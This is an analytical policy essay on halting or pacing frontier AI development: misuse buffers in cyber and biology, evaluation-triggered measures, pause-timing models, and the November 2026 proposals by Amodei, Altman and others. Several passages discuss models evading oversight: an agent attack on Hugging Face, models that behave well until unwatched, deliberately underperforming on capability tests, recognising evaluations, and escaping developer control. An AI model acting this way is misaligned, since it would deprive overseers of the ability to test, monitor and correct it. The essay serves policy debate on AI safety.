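Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, add that controlling which systems people build becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. They recommend reducing the damage a given ability does once it has spread. Their argument has become stronger since then, because three models in turn led open-weight models at hacking between June and August 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation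 (CAISI) found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, and then GLM-5.3 overtook both.

In cybersecurity, the case against a halt is convincing, because defenders benefit from the same models and society could recover from even a very bad attack. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* goes further and claims that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." That may be true of a browser that updates itself. It is much less likely for a water company with 20-year-old equipment, but halting training would not get that equipment replaced.

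Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if infrastructure turns out to be very hard to secure, attacks could still do enormous damage. That risk is a reason to slow down, even if each individual buffer looks long enough.

### Why biology may be different

Some people accept Toner's argument about hacking but reject it for biological weapons, for two reasons. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer. A buffer also has to protect against every attempt, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

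Filters are also no use on a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that cheap local models have made it impossible to detect misuse for weapons or enforce guardrails, although it concludes that governments need a different approach to managing the risk. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. It also judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had for several months been treating their strongest models as possibly able to help novices make known weapons.

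If GLM-5.2's biological ability is in line with its overall ability, the buffer for that level of help has already ended. That would weaken the case for halting over help to novices with known pathogens, because a halt cannot recall a model that is already out. Screening DNA orders would still work against someone with an uncensored model, since the model cannot supply the DNA.

The case for a halt is stronger for abilities that no model has yet. Anthropic places its strongest models below its CB-2 threshold, at which a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. If a company trained such a model and others followed, an open-weight version might be available within a year, long before anyone could build enough vaccine factories. Unlike the search for software flaws, stockpiling masks and building factories do not require the dangerous model. A worldwide halt would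 therefore give defenders in biology a full extra year to prepare while depriving them of little they need.

The benefit of a shorter delay is easy to exaggerate. Suppose an open-weight model of this kind would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Delaying it by six months would avoid half a percentage point of risk, or 5,000 expected deaths. A general halt would also delay medical research, and that delay might cause more deaths than this or far fewer. The case for a halt is stronger if the attack could kill hundreds of millions, and people's views on halting often depend on how seriously they take that possibility.

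Developers could avoid much of this loss by stopping only the training that makes models better at designing or producing pathogens. Anthropic claims to have held back certain AI research skills in Fable 5.2 without damaging its coding, which suggests that selective limits are possible. However, the biology useful for making weapons overlaps heavily with the biology useful for making vaccines, and anyone who downloads a model can train it further on what the developer left out.

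### Which result would justify which measure

| Evaluation result | Measure it would justify |
|---|---|
| A model scores highly on knowledge and planning tests, but nobody has measured its effect on real work | Refusals, classifiers and a new uplift trial |
| Testers get past a dangerous model's filters with simple techniques | No general release until the filters hold |
| A model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems | Early access for defenders, vetted users, strong security for the weights and no open release |
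| An open-weight model matches that ability | Emergency patching; a halt would no longer keep the ability from attackers |
| In a laboratory trial, a model makes novices or small trained groups several times as likely to succeed | The same limits on access, plus compulsory screening of DNA orders |
| A model can stand in for scarce weapons specialists, or tests of one model suggest that its successor will | A stop to training that raises this ability, at every developer close to reaching it |

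Astra and Mythos clearly meet the condition in the third row, and their developers have taken most of the measures it lists. In biology, the published evidence supports placing them in the first row. A trial with current models could move them to the fifth, but nobody has published one.

No published result puts a model in the last row, although Anthropic was less sure about Mythos 5 than about earlier models. The stop should begin when a model comes close to this threshold, for example when its weapon designs no longer fail on feasibility or when it starts to contribute ideas that experts consider new. If a company waits until it has confirmed the ability, it will already have created weights that someone could steal.

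That stop would have to include Chinese developers. If only American companies stopped, a Chinese company could reach the same level about a year after they would have. If it then published the model's weights, no one could withdraw the ability.

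## Whether the risk of losing control is a reason to halt now or later

Withholding a model from customers does little to prevent harm the model causes on its own, because its developer still trains it and uses it internally. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so checks on customers would not have stopped it. Altman has said that the companies' older safety frameworks focused on releasing finished models and that attention now has to shift to development, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

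Better containment and monitoring during training can reduce the risk of losing control. Anyone who wants to halt development because of this risk has to argue that models' capabilities will outgrow these protections and that nobody will notice in time.

### The argument for stopping at once

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest version of this argument. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to overpower them, but at some point they will have to rely on the same methods to control a system strong enough to do so. The methods must then work the first time. Rocket engineers can learn from rockets that explode, but a superintelligence with goals different from ours would not let anyone correct it.

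If they are right, no evaluation can give a final warning before people lose control of an AI system, because a test of a weaker system doesn't recreate the dangerous conditions and a realistic test of the stronger one could itself cause the loss of control.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty based on this view, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and bans research towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. People could keep using existing, safe applications. The researchers thought the treaty would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but admitted that the political will did not exist. They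 also warned that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

That warning is a reason to act early. Inspectors can find a training run that needs a giant data centre, but if developers learn to train equally dangerous models with far fewer chips, inspectors will have to monitor many more sites. A halt could therefore become harder to enforce every year, even if the danger were still far off.

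### Whether there would be a warning

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of an AI disaster is not fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and sees no explanation of how Amodei would know when to keep his promise to stop.

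A better reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that failures vary in severity, and the first clear ones have so far been recoverable. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of warning shot that Carlsmith expected, and it led to pauses and new monitoring.

Such warnings are most useful against agents that overreach clumsily, and would be much less useful against a model that could tell when people were watching it and waited until they stopped.

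Capability tests can give a warning before a model misbehaves, because evaluators can measure most of the skills it would need to escape its developer's control. A model could deliberately underperform on these tests, but it would already need considerable skill to hide an ability from several competent teams.

The argument for stopping at once therefore shows that a company should not wait for a model to try to escape before pausing, though it doesn't show that every test is useless. The company has to pause when a model approaches the skills it would need to escape and the company can no longer check what the model is inclined to do with them.

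### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for a pause was a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of technology. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, but Altman and Amodei did not. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who study AI's effects on society, said the letter concentrated on hypothetical threats and ignored the misuse already happening.

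No laboratory paused. In his September essay, Amodei explains why he still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra months. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

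His reasoning is somewhat persuasive, but it is easier to accept in hindsight. Nobody in 2023 knew how quickly models would become agents. A pause could also have given governments time to write rules and build institutions to test models. AISI began work only that year, and a mature testing institute would have been useful before companies started giving models access to their own code.

Amodei now thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities and developers spent that time on alignment. Alignment means making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his other priorities for that time as better-run monitoring and sandboxes, interpretability, and testing.

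### The case against stopping early

People who accept that a halt may eventually be necessary can still think it is too soon for one. A pause uses up political support, and the public may be unwilling to back a second one if nothing seems to come of the first. Rivals who don't pause catch up. Researchers also learn more about a dangerous model by studying one that closely resembles it than by studying one several generations older.

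If advanced AI would save lives, delaying it also means that more people die. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence, Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Under many of the assumptions he tries, it is best to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

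About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 30 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would still reduce the expected number of deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than roughly 0.4 percentage points.

Someone who thinks a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10% to 9% should therefore accept the delay, even if they count only people alive today, but someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should not. Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, and including them would make the case for delay much stronger. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would start saving lives quickly, which is doubtful because new drugs need years of trials.

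This is the strongest argument for continuing development, but it applies mainly to systems that don't exist yet. A halt to training would leave current models available, and they can already help medical researchers.

### When a pause does the most good

Suppose developers can pause only once, for six months. Suppose also that they would make one unit of safety progress a month if they paused now, and three a month if they paused just before models became dangerous, because the models they studied would be more like the dangerous ones. Pausing now would then yield 6 units, and a perfectly timed later pause would yield 18.

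But developers who wait might miss the right moment and get nothing. If they have a probability *p* of stopping in time, waiting yields 18*p* units on average. That is better than 6 only if *p* is greater than one third.

A threshold of one third is too low if missing the moment to pause would be disastrous, because the first few units of safety progress may be worth more than the later ones. The table assumes a 20% risk of catastrophe without a pause and 5% after a perfectly timed late pause, and varies how much an early pause helps.

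| Assumption about safety work | Risk after pausing now | Chance of stopping in time that would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models teach researchers almost nothing | 19% | more than 7% |
| Every unit of progress reduces the risk equally | 15% | more than 33% |
| The first units help more than later ones | 10% | more than 67% |
| The first units do nearly all the good | 6% | more than 93% |

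Amodei's view of 2023 corresponds to the first row. If today's models are a gold mine, a row much further down now applies, and waiting is justified only with a far more reliable alarm. His argument for slowing down therefore supports stopping earlier than he wants, unless his worries about rivals and lost benefits outweigh it.

Stopping in time requires the tests to detect the danger, the result to arrive early enough, and the company or government to act on it. If each independently had an 80% chance of happening, all three would happen about 51% of the time. A 51% chance would justify waiting in the second row but not in the third.

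Judging by the record of 2026, an 80% chance at each stage seems optimistic for the whole field, because the outcome may depend on the weakest company. OpenAI's tests identified Astra as dangerous in cybersecurity, and OpenAI slowed its work on the model but soon began releasing it. Warnings about automated research have worked less well. METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's threshold for accelerating research. Tests of a model's inclinations work even less well, because models increasingly recognise them.

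Developers are more likely to stop in time if they aim to stop before the ideal moment. If a somewhat early pause yields two units a month and they have a 90% chance of managing it, they can expect 10.8 units, compared with 9 from a 50% chance of stopping at the last moment. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to stop at an early warning, even if some warnings turn out to be false.

The model also treats safety work as one activity, but some of it, such as fixing sandboxes, access controls and monitors, doesn't require a more dangerous AI model. Anthropic said its delay to pre-training helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that handle reinforcement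 learning, pre-training and running the models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is moving over 100 more.

A count of issues doesn't show how serious they were. But if even a small fraction would have let an agent escape, the best time to look for them was before training the next model. The argument for halting later is stronger for alignment research, which may depend on seeing how a more capable model reasons.

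### Stopping alone

If every developer joined a pause, they could pause now and still pause again later. A country that paused alone could stop for much less time before losing its lead. A six-month American pause would use up most of the US lead over Chinese developers if those developers kept their current pace.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues first that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI before democracies do. He also thinks a leading company can influence its competitors to adopt better safety practices. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. A company that stopped would lose some of this influence.

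thezvi accepts that the influence exists but thinks it comes at too high a price, because a leader that races also encourages everyone else to race. Amodei himself admits that the method still works to some extent from second place. A company could therefore fall slightly behind without giving up all its influence, although one that stopped for years probably would.

On China, thezvi thinks the United States has more room than Amodei suggests, since a country that is good at following may be much slower at advancing the frontier by itself. He adds that Amodei's objection seems to concern a pause that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say, as the blogger Scott Alexander has requested, whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. The answer matters because someone who opposes only a unilateral pause should be working hard for an international one, while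 someone who would oppose both has to rely on AI's benefits and on confidence that developers can make it safe.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in a 2022 essay that people dismiss slowing AI development too quickly. Scientists and governments have held back other technologies despite their economic or medical value. Biologists, for example, agreed to a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. She also questioned the comparison with an arms race, because winning an arms race leaves the winner safer, but if nobody can control the AI being developed, every country is better off if nobody builds it.

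The comparison with biology is limited because the DNA experiments were not worth hundreds of billions of dollars at the time, and a few scientific meetings could reach most of the people doing them. Grace's point about the race is stronger, but only governments that believe the danger is real will find it persuasive. A government that thinks its own engineers can control the system will still want to build it first.

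*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives a different reason to doubt the value of a lead. They expect that a country close to dominating the world through AI would provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They propose deterrence rather than a general halt. Still, if a lead that large provokes an attack, a country would lose less by giving up part of it than Amodei fears.

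### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants the United States to pause AI research and development before it has an international agreement. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for the pause to start as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Under this plan, the government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they must to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China down.

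This urgency comes from a disagreement about how long safety work will take. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, even with AI's help in safety research. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States can't get enough time by slowing down alone. Amodei rarely mentions international coordination in his November essay, and Lifland infers that Amodei considers a domestic slowdown nearly sufficient.

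Neither side can prove how many years alignment needs. Anyone who agrees with Lifland should treat negotiations with China as the main task and companies' voluntary delays mainly as a way to gain time to negotiate. Negotiators can build a little on the White House agreement to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in his November essay, but the hotline would not limit anyone's AI training.

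Pausing first gives China some of what it might want before China has conceded anything. The plan to resume if the talks fail partly answers this objection, since a pause that can end is still something to bargain with. A fixed length, say three months, would also limit the damage if China used the pause to catch up, because a six-month lead would shrink by at most half. But three months would be too short for much alignment research, so the pause's value would depend almost entirely on whether the talks made progress.

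Domestic antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break it. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination will need government support, and NDTV Profit reports that he favours limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. Altman said in September that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to start reassuring the public. That is true of safety cases and audits, which each company can adopt separately, but an agreement among rivals to stop training is much riskier legally without government support.

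### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals that rejected a general halt. Amodei outlined a law, while Altman and Brockman asked the leading laboratories to agree on shared limits.

Amodei's proposed law goes beyond embedded evaluators and outside testing. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally, or prepare to release one. A regulator could block any of these steps if the risk to the public was unacceptable or if safety and security had not kept up with the model's capabilities. The law would therefore cover training and internal use, which controls on customers leave out.

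The fourth of his five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A regulator could extend the wait substantially. Human researchers could use that time to study the model.

thezvi welcomes required risk assessments and tests but doubts that they will have much force. He thinks a company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the letter of the law and revealed little. He is also disappointed with the evaluators' access so far, which he says falls short of what employees have because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

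OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while insisting that companies must continue to build smarter AI. Developers could exceed the limits only with adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules.

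Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and give up human control. This is a stronger commitment than a promise to be careful, because it accepts that never building superintelligence might be the right choice. But without a first limit, nobody can say which evaluation result would make OpenAI act on that commitment.

In the timing model, the capability thresholds in both proposals depend on the chance of stopping in time. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to every sufficiently advanced model, including one that passes all its tests. It gives people time to discover a problem that the evaluations missed.

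### How much delay each measure would produce

Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days on its own. The AI Futures Project has estimated how long this and other measures would delay two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which would match the best human researchers and fully automate AI research and development. The second is what the group calls a top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

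| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pre-training six weeks late while other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate figure |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in training achieves so little because Anthropic's researchers can continue other work and use much of it when training begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even five times that estimate would be only 10 to 15 days. The six-week delay may still be worthwhile for the security repairs, but it hardly changes when dangerous models will arrive.

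Waiting periods have a larger effect because they recur. Anthropic took five months to go from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, with one version in between, so each step took about 75 days. A 60- to 90-day wait would usually leave its researchers working with a model about one version behind the newest. Because they could still use that older model, the total delay would be much shorter than the sum of the waits.

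The AI Futures Project describes these estimates, which are medians of very wide distributions, as highly uncertain. They depend on how much faster AI makes research and how quickly that effect grows, which METR could estimate only roughly even from inside Anthropic. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by making many small updates. Fourteen successive improvements of 5% each would almost double a model's performance.

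Amodei hopes his plan will gain a year or two, but by the model's estimates, even the wait he recommends would gain only two to five months. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, postponing the first milestone by a year would require a wait of 12 to 18 months. The regulator could extend the wait that long, but it would then begin to resemble a halt to AI-assisted research.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the AI industry should stop rather than slow down. He had earlier compared it to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei seemed to want to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026) raised his estimate of Amodei's preferred speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

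Häggström's figure is close to what the AI Futures estimates imply. If the second milestone were 18 months away, a four-week delay would be like slowing from 90 km/h to about 86, and the 60 to 90-day wait would be like slowing to between 70 and 75. He is right that neither slowdown would help much if the edge is close and the driver can't see it.

The comparison with driving in fog works less well as an argument for stopping completely. A driver can wait for fog to lift, and stopping doesn't put other drivers in more danger. AI developers would have to reduce their uncertainty by studying the models they have, and they can't be sure that their rivals would stop too. If developers can learn a great deal from current models, as Amodei claims, they would still have plenty to study during a halt. The uncertainty about rivals is the more serious difficulty.

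### Limiting computing power instead

The AI Futures Project prefers caps on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and AI models that do research need chips to run, so a cap would limit both. It would apply whether or not anyone had detected a dangerous model. Regulators would have to know how many chips a company has and what it uses them for, but they wouldn't have to decide whether a model was trustworthy.

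That judgement is the main difficulty with pacing by safety cases, and the group has separately argued against setting the pace this way for now. Lifland says that with today's methods of risk assessment, contested judgement calls about blocking models "seem intractable to avoid". Estimates of the yearly risk from a model's own actions can differ by a factor of 40, so a company and a regulator could examine the same safety case in good faith and reach opposite conclusions. The company would also know far more about its model than the regulator would. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he thinks that is better than leaving the decision to the companies.

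Caps also have problems. Companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so some would be tempted to report research as customer use. A cap also restricts a careful company as much as a careless one, unless it exempts safety research, and then regulators have to judge what counts as safety research. Researchers also keep finding ways to do more with each chip. If efficiency doubled every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years, so regulators would have to halve the cap each year to hold research to its original scale.

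Even so, a cap has an advantage over a threshold when evaluations are unreliable. If a regulator sets the cap too low, companies lose time but can recover some of it later. The mistake may be irreversible if evaluators fail to notice that a model able to resist correction has crossed a capability threshold. A regulator could use both, with a cap to slow research from the start and thresholds to order a complete stop sooner if tests reveal danger.

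A cap that applied only in the United States would gain at most as much time as the American lead over China. Extending it to China would require inspections in both countries, and the draft treaty's limits on chips show what those inspections might involve. The negotiations could take years, so it makes sense to begin them before any test result justifies a halt.
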